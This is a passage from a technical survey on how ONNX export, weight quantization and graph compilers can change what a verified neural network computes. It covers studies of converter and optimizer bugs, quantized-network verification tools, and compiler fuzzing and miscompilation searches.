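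The mismatches were hard to predict from the operators involved. Faulty and correct synthetic networks used almost the same operators, but 312 of the 320 faulty ones contained a sequence of operators that did not appear in any correct network. The converters' own test suites contained few of these sequences. Large opset releases were only weakly correlated with more bug reports (0.34). Ren and colleagues found that version changes do cause errors, but these changes do not seem to explain most converter failures.

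In *OODTE*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) tested the ONNX Optimizer, which is used at a later step to rewrite a file into a simpler one that should compute the same thing, without changing the precision of its numbers. They optimized 130 public models and compared each with its original, using 5,500 photographs for the image models. Outputs changed for 28 of 93 classifiers, 5 of 30 object detection and segmentation models, and 1 of 7 text models, though the text model's differences were negligible. The classifiers' top answer never changed, but some lower-ranked answers did. In the worst case, an old version of ResNet-50, the ten highest-ranked classes differed on 13% of images. The boxes from some detectors also moved noticeably.

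These changes would not break a proof that the top class stays the same on the tested images, but they could break a proof about the position of a box or the ranking of alternatives. The study traced 15 bugs, of which 12 caused crashes and two changed outputs. In one of those two, the optimizer silently upgraded files from version 3 of the ONNX format to version 4, which affected most of the altered classifiers. In the other, a step that should merge a normalization layer into the preceding convolution left extra operations in the graph.

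Recent results for well-known models are better, as Rane's strict fp32 conversions showed. Following the documented recipes also exposed five converter defects. All five ended in an error, but two did so only when the runtime loaded an export that had seemed to succeed. Default settings were less reliable than strict ones. TensorRT's default fp32 build permits a lower-precision format for matrix multiplication, and this build changed 9 of the 7,854 decisions of MobileNetV3, an image classifier designed for phones.

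Comparing single outputs can also miss the effect on a system that acts repeatedly, where small errors can matter more because each action changes what the system sees next. *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior* (2026) tested SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, with 300 trials on each of two sets of tasks. On one set, the PyTorch version succeeded in 73.3% of trials and the ONNX version in 74.0%. On the other, the rates were 56.7% and 33.0%. An earlier conversion produced actions very similar to PyTorch's at each step (a cosine similarity of about 0.98) but failed every task. The experiment did not isolate the cause, so the export, the 16-bit precision or the runtime could be responsible.

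### Making the definitions precise

As early as 2019, Cai, Zhou and colleagues, in *Sionnx*, considered ONNX's tests insufficient to establish whether a runtime follows the standard, and built a tool to generate more. ONNX's operators group has listed a "clear and unambiguous specification" among its goals. For aeronautics, in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) proposed extending another exchange format, NNEF, so that engineers can trace how an implementation divides a trained network among parallel processors.

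The most developed safety effort for ONNX is Safe ONNX (SONNX), a working group writing a restricted version of the standard, called a safety profile, for uses such as aircraft. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* names Airbus, Thales and the French research bodies ONERA and CEA among the participants. In the talk *SONNX*, Jenn (2026) described the aim as meeting industrial safety requirements without diverging from ONNX.

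The group defines each operator in ordinary language, in formulas and through examples, and then formally at two levels. The upper level states the mathematics, and the lower level describes an implementation with concrete data structures. A proof shows that the implementation follows the mathematics, and a tool then extracts C code from the implementation. Developers can use this code as a reference for testing faster implementations. According to Critical Software, a companion paper does the same for whole graphs. Its upper level allows several execution orders, and its lower level fixes one, with a proof that this order is correct.

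By late 2026 SONNX had covered only part of ONNX and had not yet produced a complete verified runtime. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code accompanying one of the group's 2026 papers, contains specifications and proofs for some operators. Its example network is a logistic regression, far simpler than the networks most verifiers analyse. Existing runtimes still use their own optimized routines.

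### Two functions from one file

A verifier has its own code for reading an ONNX file and its own definition of each operator. Let f_V be the function the verifier derives from the file, and f_R the function the runtime derives from it. The verifier proves that a property holds for f_V on every input in a set S. The result carries over to f_R only if the two functions agree on S, or differ by less than the margin allows.

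Consider a network that resizes a row of two values (a, b) to four by linear interpolation and outputs the third. We want to prove that the output stays below 1.9 when a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 1.9 and 2.1. A verifier that applies the half_pixel rule computes 0.25a + 0.75b, which is at most 0.275 + 1.575 = 1.85, so it proves the property. A runtime that applies the asymmetric rule returns b, which is 2 at the centre of the region and can reach 2.1. Exact arithmetic would not help, because the error comes from the resizing rule, not rounding.

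Hashing the file does not detect this either, because both tools read the same bytes. Comparing the tools' outputs is more useful. With ε set to zero, a verifier that propagates ranges should return a single value for each score, apart from its allowance for rounding, and the user can compare these values with the runtime's outputs on ordinary inputs. This would expose the resizing error above. It could still miss an error that affects only certain inputs, such as a branch lost in tracing, so the user also needs to compare the exported graph with the original program on inputs that take each branch.

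## Quantizing the weights and activations

Exporting a network should not change its numbers, but quantization changes them deliberately. An 8-bit integer takes a quarter of the memory of an fp32 number, and integer arithmetic uses less power, so engineers often quantize networks that run on phones, cars and small devices. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, give the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a computer designed to run 8-bit networks. Along with the weights, engineers usually quantize the activations, which are the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next.

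### The arithmetic

The standard scheme turns a real number x into an integer q, which stands for the approximate value x̂:

q = clamp(round(x / s) + z), x̂ = s · (q − z).

The scale s is the gap between neighbouring values that the integers can represent. The zero point z is the integer that represents the real number 0. The clamp replaces any result outside the integer type's range (0 to 255 for unsigned 8-bit integers) with the nearest end of that range.

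Suppose a layer's activations normally lie between −1 and 4.1. With scale s = 0.02 and zero point z = 50, −1 becomes 0 and 4.1 becomes 255. The value 1.234 becomes round(61.7) + 50 = 112, which stands for 1.24. Inside the range, the error is never more than half the scale, here 0.01. But an activation of 5 gives 300, which the clamp reduces to 255, and 255 stands for 4.1. This error, called saturation, has no limit because it grows with the activation's distance from the range.

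Extra bits do not necessarily prevent saturation. In *QEBVerif*, Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) quantized the aircraft controller described earlier to several widths, always reserving two bits for the whole-number part of each hidden value. The extra bits therefore made the steps between values finer but barely raised the largest value a hidden neuron could hold, which was 3.94 at 6 bits, 3.98 at 8 bits and just under 4 at 10 bits.

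A quantized layer multiplies integers and adds up the products. The product of two 8-bit integers can need 16 bits, and the sum needs more. Henzinger and colleagues give a safe width of 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits for the sum of n products of k-bit numbers. A neuron with 784 inputs therefore needs 27 bits at k = 8, which fits in the 32-bit registers, called accumulators, that chips usually use for the sum.

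The layer then rescales the sum to its output scale. For example, with all zero points at 0, weights of 0.40 and −0.25 at a scale of 0.01 become 40 and −25, and inputs of 1.00 and 0.64 at a scale of 0.02 become 50 and 32. The accumulator holds 40 × 50 − 25 × 32 = 1,200. If the output scale is 0.05, the layer multiplies this by 0.01 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.004 and gets 4.8, which rounds to 5 and represents 0.25. The exact answer is 0.24. The integers represented the weights and inputs exactly, so the whole error comes from rounding the output.

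Frameworks also merge steps to save time. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, describe how a ReLU can be merged into the clamp, since both impose a lower limit, and a normalization layer into the layer before it. A verifier has to model the merged version, because rounding once can give a different result from rounding twice.

### Quantizing after training or during it

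Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a trained network. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Compression Methods for Edge Devices* reports that post-training quantization often reduces accuracy significantly and that retraining can recover some of the loss.

How much accuracy is lost depends on the network. One of Zhang, Song and Sun's classifiers of handwritten digits scored 97.07% before quantization, 97.04% at 6 bits and 96.01% at 4 bits, without retraining. A smaller digit classifier, discussed below, fell from 94.7% to below 90% at 6 bits. Quantization does not guarantee that a proved property survives, with or without retraining. Retraining also changes the weights before the final rounding, so an earlier proof covers neither the retrained network nor its integer version.

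### How rounding can erase a margin

Consider a classifier with one positive input x and two classes, A and B. Class A scores 0.34x and class B scores 0.26x. A verifier can prove that A wins by at least 0.04 for every x between 0.5 and 1.5.

Quantizing the weights at a scale of 0.1 turns 0.34 into round(3.4) = 3 and 0.26 into round(2.6) = 3, so both now represent 0.3. The two scores are then equal for every x, and the predicted class depends on how the software breaks ties. At x = 1, each score has moved by δ = 0.04 and the original margin was 0.08, exactly 2δ, so the margin condition no longer guarantees the class.

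A finer scale would fix this example, but so would a coarser one.

| Scale | Weight for A | Weight for B | Margin at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

### Robustness and the number of bits

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that a proof of robustness at one precision does not imply robustness at a lower precision, or even at a higher one. They built a network with one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs, and ran it with one, two and three bits after the binary point. The network was robust with one and three bits but not with two for one set of inputs, and robust only with two bits for another set.

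They then tested how often this matters in a trained digit classifier with 890 neurons. A verifier for real-valued networks checked whether tiny changes to the pixels could alter the answer, and an exact method did the same for versions quantized to 6 to 10 bits. Both methods finished on 244 images. The table shows how often the verdict on the original network was wrong for the quantized one.

| Bits | Accuracy of quantized network | Original robust, quantized not | Quantized robust, original not |
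|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 6-bit figure overstates the problem with proofs, because that network misclassified more than a quarter of the images without any attack, which an ordinary accuracy test would have caught. The 8-bit network is more worrying because it was only 2.5 points less accurate than the original on these images, yet the proof was wrong for 7 of the 244. At 10 bits there was still one wrong verdict in each direction.

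Individual images did not follow the overall trend. Some were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10. Also, 20% of the attacks found for the original network did not transfer to the 9-bit and 10-bit versions.

Giacobbe and colleagues also examined a network that predicts students' mathematics scores out of 100. They calculated the largest difference in predicted score between two students who were identical except for gender. It was 15 points at 10 bits, 17 at 7 bits and 22 at 6 bits. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the growing bias.

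A later study, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), found that lower precision tended to make a small digit classifier more robust, and that 1-bit weights worked best. But this experiment used only one attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in the direction given by the network's gradient. Giacobbe and colleagues found that even a repeated version of this attack missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images at 7 bits and none at 10. Some of the apparent gain at low precision may therefore come from the attack missing more vulnerable images.

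Huang and colleagues compared four networks with their quantized versions. The originals resisted attacks better when the allowed change was small, but worse when it was large. The comparison counts every unsolved case as a successful defence, and the quantized networks had more unsolved cases, so it probably overstates their robustness. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) reports early results from image classifiers in which harmful quantization errors were rare and hard to predict, but significant when they occurred.

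### Verifying the integer network directly

The most direct solution is to prove the property for the integer network itself. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows, so the verifier doesn't need to consider the order of additions, as it would with floating-point numbers.

Giacobbe and colleagues used a bit-vector solver, a program that represents numbers as strings of bits and models operations as the hardware performs them. They wrote a formula that is satisfied by any input that lies within ε of a given image and that the network's integer arithmetic assigns to a different class. Any input that satisfies the formula is an attack. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the network is robust within ε of that image.

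This method is exact but slow. The median check took 18 minutes at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. These times depended on rearranging each long sum into a balanced tree. When the solver added the terms from left to right, it timed out on every network above 6 bits. On a larger network of 2,238 neurons, the method proved robustness for 99% of the tested images at 6 bits and timed out on all of them at 7 bits.

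Henzinger and colleagues made the solver faster by first calculating a range for every neuron. For example, if the range shows that a neuron never reaches its upper limit, the formula can omit that case. They tested a 6-bit digit classifier with the same layer sizes as the 890-neuron network. At the largest of four radii, their method solved 55.7% of the images, compared with 1.0% for the earlier method. Most of the gain came from removing impossible cases. Without that step, the share of images solved across all radii fell from 81% to 23%.

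Huang and colleagues instead turned the network into an integer program, a set of linear constraints whose unknowns are whole numbers. To model y = round(x), for example, they require y to be an integer with x − 0.5 < y ≤ x + 0.5. Their tool, EQV, was the first to represent PyTorch's quantization scheme, which has zero points and arbitrary scales. Earlier tools handled only simpler schemes, often ones whose scales are all powers of two.

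EQV tries faster methods before it uses the exact solver. One passes ranges through the network, as in ordinary verification, but allows for rounding, which can widen or narrow a range. A value between 3.4 and 3.6 can round to 3 or 4, so the width of the range grows from 0.2 to 1. A value between 3.1 and 3.4 always rounds to 3, so the range shrinks to a single value. EQV also searches for attacks by following gradients. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the search uses the rounded values but calculates gradients as if rounding left them unchanged.

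Range analysis settles many cases when the allowed change is small, and the attack search settles many when it is large. The hardest cases lie in between, near the largest change the network can withstand. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, EQV proved 88% of images robust at a radius of 4 and left 11% undecided after 30 minutes per image. At a radius of 8, it proved 16% and left 82% undecided.

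### Why quantized networks are harder to verify

A ReLU has two linear pieces, but its 8-bit version is a step function with up to 256 levels. Verification methods that exploit the linear pieces lose most of their advantage on the step function.

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the property can include bit-by-bit logical operations on the outputs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying real-valued ReLU networks.

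The PSPACE-hardness theorem doesn't show that checking an 8-bit classifier for robustness is PSPACE-hard, because its proof uses numbers whose bit width can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and properties more general than comparisons between scores. For a fixed width such as 8 bits, a counterexample is a short list of integers that can be checked by running the network once, so the search for one is in NP. The practical difficulty at 8 bits comes from the size of the networks and the staircase functions that rounding introduces.

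### Different rules for rounding

An exact proof about integers depends on the rounding rule. EQV's constraints round ties up, so 2.5 becomes 3. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, round ties to the nearest even integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. Giacobbe and colleagues drop the fractional part, so 2.9 becomes 2. Each rule matches some real software or hardware, but a proof under one does not automatically hold for a chip that uses another. A proof can also depend on assumptions about overflow. Giacobbe and colleagues assume that the accumulator is always wide enough, but a chip with a narrower one could turn a large positive sum into a negative number.

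### Bounding the difference between the two networks

The other approach is to keep the proof about the original network and prove separately that the quantized network stays close to it. QEBVerif, a tool by Zhang, Song and Sun, takes an input region and a bound and tries to prove that the two networks' outputs differ by less than the bound for every quantized input in the region.

Subtracting one network's output range from the other's usually gives a poor bound. If both outputs lie between 2 and 3, subtraction shows only that they differ by at most 1, even if they never differ by more than 0.01 on the same input. QEBVerif instead tracks the difference through each layer. If Ŵ and x̂ are the quantized versions of the weights W and inputs x, then

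Ŵx̂ − Wx = Ŵ(x̂ − x) + (Ŵ − W)x.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of rounding this layer's weights. Suppose a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.25, x lies between 0 and 1, and the incoming difference is at most 0.02. The difference after this layer is then at most 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.055, before the layer rounds its own output.

For one of the aircraft networks at 8 bits and the smallest input region, plain subtraction gave an average error range 3.57 wide, while QEBVerif's more precise analysis gave one 0.01 wide. The precise analysis proved 24 of the 25 bounds that Zhang, Song and Sun tested, and subtraction proved none. At 4 bits, subtraction did better, with a width of 0.70 compared with 145.7 for the precise analysis. When the precise analysis fails, QEBVerif passes the problem to an exact solver, which is slower.

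Debbas and colleagues replaced the ranges with zonotopes. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so it records which values rise and fall together. If a and b are both 1 + 0.5e, the zonotope gives a − b as exactly 0, while separate ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. The method also treats rounding and clamping as one step, which introduces less uncertainty than treating them separately.

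They compared their method with QEBVerif's first stage on ten aircraft networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. With the smallest input region, their error range had an average width of 1.4, against 8.5 for QEBVerif, and the analysis took 94 milliseconds instead of 422. With the largest region, QEBVerif's range was narrower, at 435 against 706. At the second-largest region, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, so they seem to reflect the looseness of the analysis more than the effect of quantization. Their method analyzes the two networks separately and subtracts the results at the end, so much of the uncertainty about each network remains.

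The margin condition can use a separate error range for each score, which can give a sharper result than a single δ. Suppose the error in the winning score lies between −0.02 and 0.05, and the error in a rival's score lies between −0.04 and 0.01. The margin can then shrink by at most 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. With a single δ of 0.05, the margin would have to exceed 0.10.

In its classification tests, QEBVerif bounds the quantization error only for the original network's predicted class. This limits how far that class's score can fall but not how far another class's score can rise, so a user who wants to guarantee the same prediction also needs bounds on the other scores.

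Rounding errors do not always average out over many layers, so a worst-case bound is necessary. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example in which each step adds a small amount to a running total and then rounds the total. If each of 25 steps adds 0.04 and rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.1, the total should reach 1 but stays at 0, because 0.04 rounds to 0 every time. Carrying the remainder over to the next step solves the problem but requires storing an extra number.

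The table gives the largest networks in these tests. The neuron counts include inputs and outputs.

| Source | What it proves | Largest network | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | Property of the integer network | 890 neurons at 10 bits, 2,238 at 6 bits | 6 to 10 bits |
| Henzinger and colleagues | Property of the integer network | 890 neurons | 6 bits |
| Huang and colleagues | Property of the integer network | 1,818 neurons | PyTorch's default, 8 bits |
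| Zhang, Song and Sun | Bound on the difference | 4,890 neurons | 4 to 10 bits |

The tool can process networks as large as the largest entry, but it does not usually succeed at that size. At 4 bits, QEBVerif's first stage proved 88 of 150 bounds for the smallest digit classifier and only 1 of 150 for the largest.

Kushner and colleagues propose avoiding a fixed precision. Their software calculates the leading part of each number first and adds further parts only when a comparison is still undecided. In one image classifier, 92.3% of the 8.9 million comparisons needed only the first 8-bit part. The software has a high overhead, and the hardware meant to reduce it is unfinished.

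### Language models

The largest of these networks has about 4 million weights. A 7-billion-parameter language model, which is small by current standards, has more than 1,700 times as many. No available method proves a useful bound on its quantization error, so developers have to rely on testing.

The margin condition still applies to each token separately if the model always picks the token with the highest score. But an answer contains many tokens, and changing one alters the input for all the later ones. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of changing, about 26% of 300-token answers would change somewhere. Most of those changes might be harmless rewording, but a change matters more for safety where the model is choosing between refusing a request and complying with it.

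Rounding can also cancel a deliberate change to the weights. Developers sometimes adjust a trained model so that it no longer reveals particular information, a process called unlearning. Suppose this moves a weight from 0.34 to 0.31. At a scale of 0.1, both values round to 0.3, so the original and adjusted models have the same weight after quantization. If this happened to most of the weights, the quantized model could reveal the information again. A larger adjustment would be more likely to survive rounding, but it could damage the model's other abilities.

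A refusal or unlearning test on the 16-bit model doesn't establish how its 8-bit or 4-bit version behaves. Developers need to repeat the test on the quantized weights they intend to release, in the same number format. Each quantized version needs its own test, since passing at 4 bits doesn't guarantee passing at 8.

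## Compilers that change what the network computes

An exported graph specifies a calculation but not how to run it quickly on a particular chip. A graph compiler restructures the network and generates code for the chip. The outputs should stay the same apart from rounding.

Widely used graph compilers include Google's XLA, the open-source TVM, NVIDIA's TensorRT and PyTorch's TorchInductor. TVM and TensorRT usually start from a finished graph, such as an ONNX file. PyTorch's `torch.compile` instead builds its graph while the program runs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a component called TorchDynamo records the tensor operations in the Python program, and TorchInductor then turns them into C++ for CPUs or into Triton, a language for GPU kernels.

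### How a graph compiler works

A compiler first converts the network into its own intermediate representation (IR), which is easier to transform. It then applies a series of transformations called passes. *NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports 61 graph-level passes in TVM and up to 58 lower-level ones.

Some compiler passes rewrite the network's graph. For example, if a network computes (aA)(bB), where a and b are numbers and A and B are matrices, the compiler can compute ab(AB) instead, which scales one matrix rather than two. Another rewrite, constant folding, computes in advance any part of the network that doesn't depend on the input.

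Other passes choose a tensor's layout, the order in which its values sit in memory. For example, TVM can store an image's channels in groups of four so that the processor handles four values at once. The neighbouring operations then have to use each value's new position. Liu and colleagues found seven bugs in TVM's code for these layout changes.

Fusion merges several operations into one kernel. If a multiplication, an addition and a ReLU run separately, each reads its input from main memory and writes its result back. A fused kernel can read once, do all three, and write once. The full tensors are often too large for the chip's fast memory, so the compiler divides them into tiles and passes one tile at a time through all three operations.

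The last stage, lowering, translates the graph into machine code. On TPUs, Google's AI chips, XLA first translates operations on whole tensors into an IR that describes loops over tiles, memory transfers and arithmetic units, then translates this IR into bundles whose instructions run in parallel. Toulme's *From JAX to VLIW* follows eight lines of code in Google's JAX framework through this process. The code contained two matrix multiplications, a normalization and a softmax, and became 250 bundles in five fused kernels.

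### Crashes, miscompilations and rounding drift

In floating point, the matrix rewrite above rounds at different steps from the original calculation, so its results differ slightly. Liu and colleagues do not count this difference as a bug.

The same rewrite also made the compiler stop with an error. When B was a 1 × 1 matrix, ONNX Runtime could treat it as the number b, leaving the rewritten graph invalid.

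A silently miscompiled program runs normally but produces wrong answers without warning. One TVM pass simplified the expression ⌊(x mod y) / i⌋ × i mod z to (x mod y) mod z. With x = 7, y = 10, i = 4 and z = 5, the original expression gives 4 and the simplified one gives 2.

Many of the serious bugs reported in `torch.compile`, PyTorch's compiler, produce wrong outputs. In the year to April 2025, PyTorch's developers marked 296 reports as high priority, and 138 of those concerned `torch.compile`. According to Li and colleagues, 57 of the 138 described wrong outputs, almost as many as described crashes. One such bug prevented OLMo, a large language model, from converging in training.

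Li and colleagues also examined 116 wrong-output bugs that developers had confirmed. About a fifth involved operations that overwrite a tensor in place, often because the compiler failed to track which variables shared memory. These figures cover only reported bugs, so they do not measure how often an ordinary model compiles incorrectly.

### Google's search for miscompilations

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google looks for these bugs in the TPU version of XLA. The compiler already had nearly 200,000 test cases covering different number formats, shapes and layouts, and a full pass runs well over a million tests. In *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers*, Roune, who once led software for a generation of TPUs, considers XLA's test suite the most comprehensive of any machine-learning compiler.

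Testing still missed some silent miscompilations because there are far too many combinations of fused operations, tile sizes and compiler settings to cover. Some errors also appear only as slow or unstable training, and long training runs take too much compute to repeat for every compiler change.

Google's engineers therefore added three kinds of search. One generates random programs and compares the TPU's results with those of a slower reference program.

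Another check uses the company's autotuner, which tries many tile sizes and settings on kernels from real workloads to find the fastest. The engineers extended it to compare each candidate's outputs with those of the default setting. This adds almost no computation because the kernels have to run anyway, but the comparison cannot reveal an error that the default setting shares.

In the third search, teams of AI agents read the compiler's source code, write tests for particular passes, reduce each failure to a small example and draft a fix. Other agents check that the test follows XLA's rules and look for mistakes in the fix. A human maintainer must approve any change. Without guidance, the agents mostly looked for crashes, which are easier to detect, so the engineers directed them towards silent errors.

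Such searches seem to be getting cheaper. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes a similar AI search by a compiler engineer. A newer model and working mode cut the cost of finding each medium-to-high-severity bug to perhaps a fifth of what it had been, though with very large error bars.

Google's work had resolved more than 142 bugs by November 2026, and another 103 fixes were under review. Most of the resolved bugs were silent miscompilations. The table shows where the fixes were made.

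| Part of the compiler | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Lowest-level code generation | 43% |
| Graph simplification and rewriting | 25% |
| Conversion and emulation of number formats | 14% |
| Code for SparseCores, extra processors on some TPUs | 10% |
| Custom kernels | 8% |

The largest group arises after the graph passes finish, so comparing the graph before and after optimization would miss many of these bugs. The shares depend on where the engineers and agents searched, so they are only a rough guide to where the remaining bugs are.

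At least two of the bugs affected customers. In one case, a fused kernel had to revisit parts of its output and add new partial sums to the old ones. To save a few bytes, the compiler had left out the record of which parts the kernel had visited, so the new sums overwrote the old ones instead of being added to them. The customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100. Google's daily checks had flagged the fault a few days earlier, but nobody had fixed it yet. In the other case, a search service silently lost about 30% of its top-ranked results. Engineers had already started on a fix after an earlier warning, so they could restore the service quickly.

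Compiler errors can also affect ordinary users. In 2025, a miscompiled top-k operation, which selects the most likely next tokens, degraded some of Claude's answers.

### Rounding that disappears inside a fused kernel

One of Google's bugs involved a program that calculates its own rounding error:

r = x − f32(f16(x)).

The program rounds x to fp16, converts the result back to fp32 and subtracts it from x to get the remainder r. Some quantization-aware training needs this remainder, as do methods that store one precise number as two less precise ones. If x is 1000.3, the nearest fp16 number is 1000.5, so r should be about −0.2.

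XLA's optimized graph still contained both conversions, but XLA by default keeps intermediate values inside a fused kernel in 32-bit registers, and the generated code skipped them. The kernel therefore calculated x − x, so all 131,072 values in the affected tensor were 0, when at least 93.7% should have been nonzero.

Extra precision usually brings a result closer to the exact answer, but this program depended on the rounding error that the extra precision removed.

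Splitting the kernel to inspect the values between its operations makes the fault disappear, because the intermediate values then go to main memory as 16-bit numbers, which performs the missing rounding. Google's tool instead leaves the kernel whole, pauses the processor at the start of the kernel and reads the registers as each instruction runs. The register values showed that neither conversion had changed x. Forcing the 16-bit rounding in that one kernel made its results match the reference exactly.

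A verifier that treats every number as exact would also calculate x − x = 0, because converting a real number between formats does not change it. Its result would therefore match the miscompiled kernel's output rather than the correct program's. Tests of the unfused network would not have revealed the fault either, because it appears only after fusion.

### An index that writes to two places

Another of Google's bugs appeared when a program replaced one element of a 300-element array. The program stored the element's position, 5, as an 8-bit integer.

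A TPU works on many elements at once, so XLA replaced the single write with a comparison. It built a list of position labels, counting up from 0, and compared each one with 5. The output took the new value where the label matched and kept the old value everywhere else.

The compiler stored the labels as 8-bit integers too, which can only hold values from −128 to 127. After 127 the labels wrapped round to −128, and they reached 0 again at position 256. Positions 5 and 261 therefore both had the label 5, and the program wrote the new value to both. The AI agents fixed the bug by storing the labels as 32-bit integers.

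In an array of up to 256 elements, no label from 0 to 127 appears twice, so a test on an array that small would pass. An accuracy test on a larger array could also miss the fault if the network rarely used element 261. When the network does use it, the size of the error depends on the difference between the old and new values, which could be any size.

### Fuzzing other compilers

Researchers also look for compiler bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. For a graph compiler, each input is a whole network. Fuzzers often use differential testing, where they compile the network, run the compiled network and a reference version on the same data, and compare the outputs.

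NNSmith, a fuzzer built by Liu and colleagues, became a standard point of comparison for later tools. It generates random networks, using a constraint solver to make the tensor shapes fit together, and compares the compiled outputs with PyTorch's. With random weights, 56.8% of networks with 20 operators produced infinities or invalid values at some point. These can cause false alarms or hide bugs, because two outputs that overflow to infinity look equal. NNSmith therefore adjusts the weights and inputs to avoid them.

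In *A Tale of Two DL Cities*, Shen, Tian and colleagues (2024) studied how compilers load networks. Their tool, OPERA, turns each use of an operator in tests written for PyTorch, Keras and ONNX into a small network. They found, for example, that TVM replaced PyTorch's Threshold operator with a ReLU. With a threshold of 2 and a replacement value of 1, Threshold changes an input of 1.5 to 1, but a ReLU leaves it at 1.5.

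Many optimizations run only when a network contains a particular pattern of operators, and random networks rarely contain it. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (Shen, Wang et al., 2026) presents OATest, which extracts these patterns from the compilers' own tests and inserts them into networks generated by NNSmith. In five 12-hour runs per tool on each of two compilers, OATest found 42 bugs and NNSmith found 5. The comparison probably understates NNSmith's original ability, since developers had already fixed 51 of the bugs it found earlier.

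Fuzzers also waste time on bugs they have already found. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, ran an existing fuzzer on three compilers and found that a single defect caused between 65% and 99% of the crash reports on each. Their own fuzzer, Reprise, stores a description of each known bug and avoids generating networks that match it. This reduced crash reports on TVM from 254 to 25.

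| Fuzzer | Software tested | Bugs | Crashes | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSmith | TVM, ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, PyTorch's exporter | 72 | 55 | 17 |
| OPERA | TVM, TensorRT, OpenVINO | 170 | 101 | 69 |
| OATest | TVM, ONNX Runtime | 42 (confirmed, of 56 found) | 36 | 6 |
| Reprise | TVM, PyTorch, ONNX Runtime | 25 | 15 | 10 |

Crashes outnumber wrong results in every row, but this is weak evidence that wrong results are rarer in the compilers. A fuzzer can detect a crash without a reference for comparison, but it detects a wrong result only if the network and its inputs expose it and the difference exceeds a tolerance. Google's engineers found mostly silent errors once they directed the search towards them.

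Fuzzers can also miss whole categories of bugs. Li and colleagues tested five fuzzers on known wrong-output bugs in `torch.compile`, and together the fuzzers detected only 33.8%. They found none of the bugs in how the compiler captures the graph, because such bugs often depend on parts of a Python program that do no arithmetic, which these fuzzers do not generate. Li and colleagues then used a language model to add such code to existing tests and found 23 new wrong-output bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them.

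A fuzzing run that finds nothing does not prove a rewrite rule correct or, by itself, bound the probability that two versions will disagree.

### Compiled code left over from earlier calls

Compiled code can also produce a wrong result because of something the program did earlier. Compilation is slow, so `torch.compile` saves the code it generates and reuses it. Before each reuse it should check that the conditions under which it generated the code still hold.

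Ge, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers*, studied 26 public reports of such reuse going wrong. In one, a program called a function that added 6 and 3 and got 9. It then called a function with the same structure that multiplied them, and got 9 again instead of 18. Each function would have passed a test on its own.

Another report describes a compiled model that kept using its old weights after the program had loaded new ones. A proof about the new weights might then not hold for the running code, even if an engineer had checked that the new weight file was the verified one.

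RONDO, a tool by Ge and colleagues, runs a sequence of calls in three ways: without compilation, with freshly compiled code, and with code reused from earlier calls. If only the reused code gives a wrong answer, the reuse caused the error. The tool found 117 bugs in four frameworks, and 35 of them depended on earlier calls.

### What counts as a bug

Feng and colleagues give an example in which rounding makes the correct answer debatable. A PyTorch program sums the softmax of some scores and rounds the sum down to a whole number. Softmax turns scores into probabilities whose exact sum is always 1, so TorchInductor replaces the sum with the constant 1, and the compiled program returns 1.

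In floating point, however, the sum of the probabilities can fall slightly below 1. With only three decimal digits, three equal probabilities would each be 0.333, and their sum would be 0.999. Rounding this down gives 0 instead of 1, so an error of 0.001 becomes an error of 1. PyTorch's developers confirmed the case as a bug.

Here too, the compiled program agrees with the theoretical model. A proof over the real numbers that the program returns 1 would hold for the compiled version but could fail for the uncompiled one.

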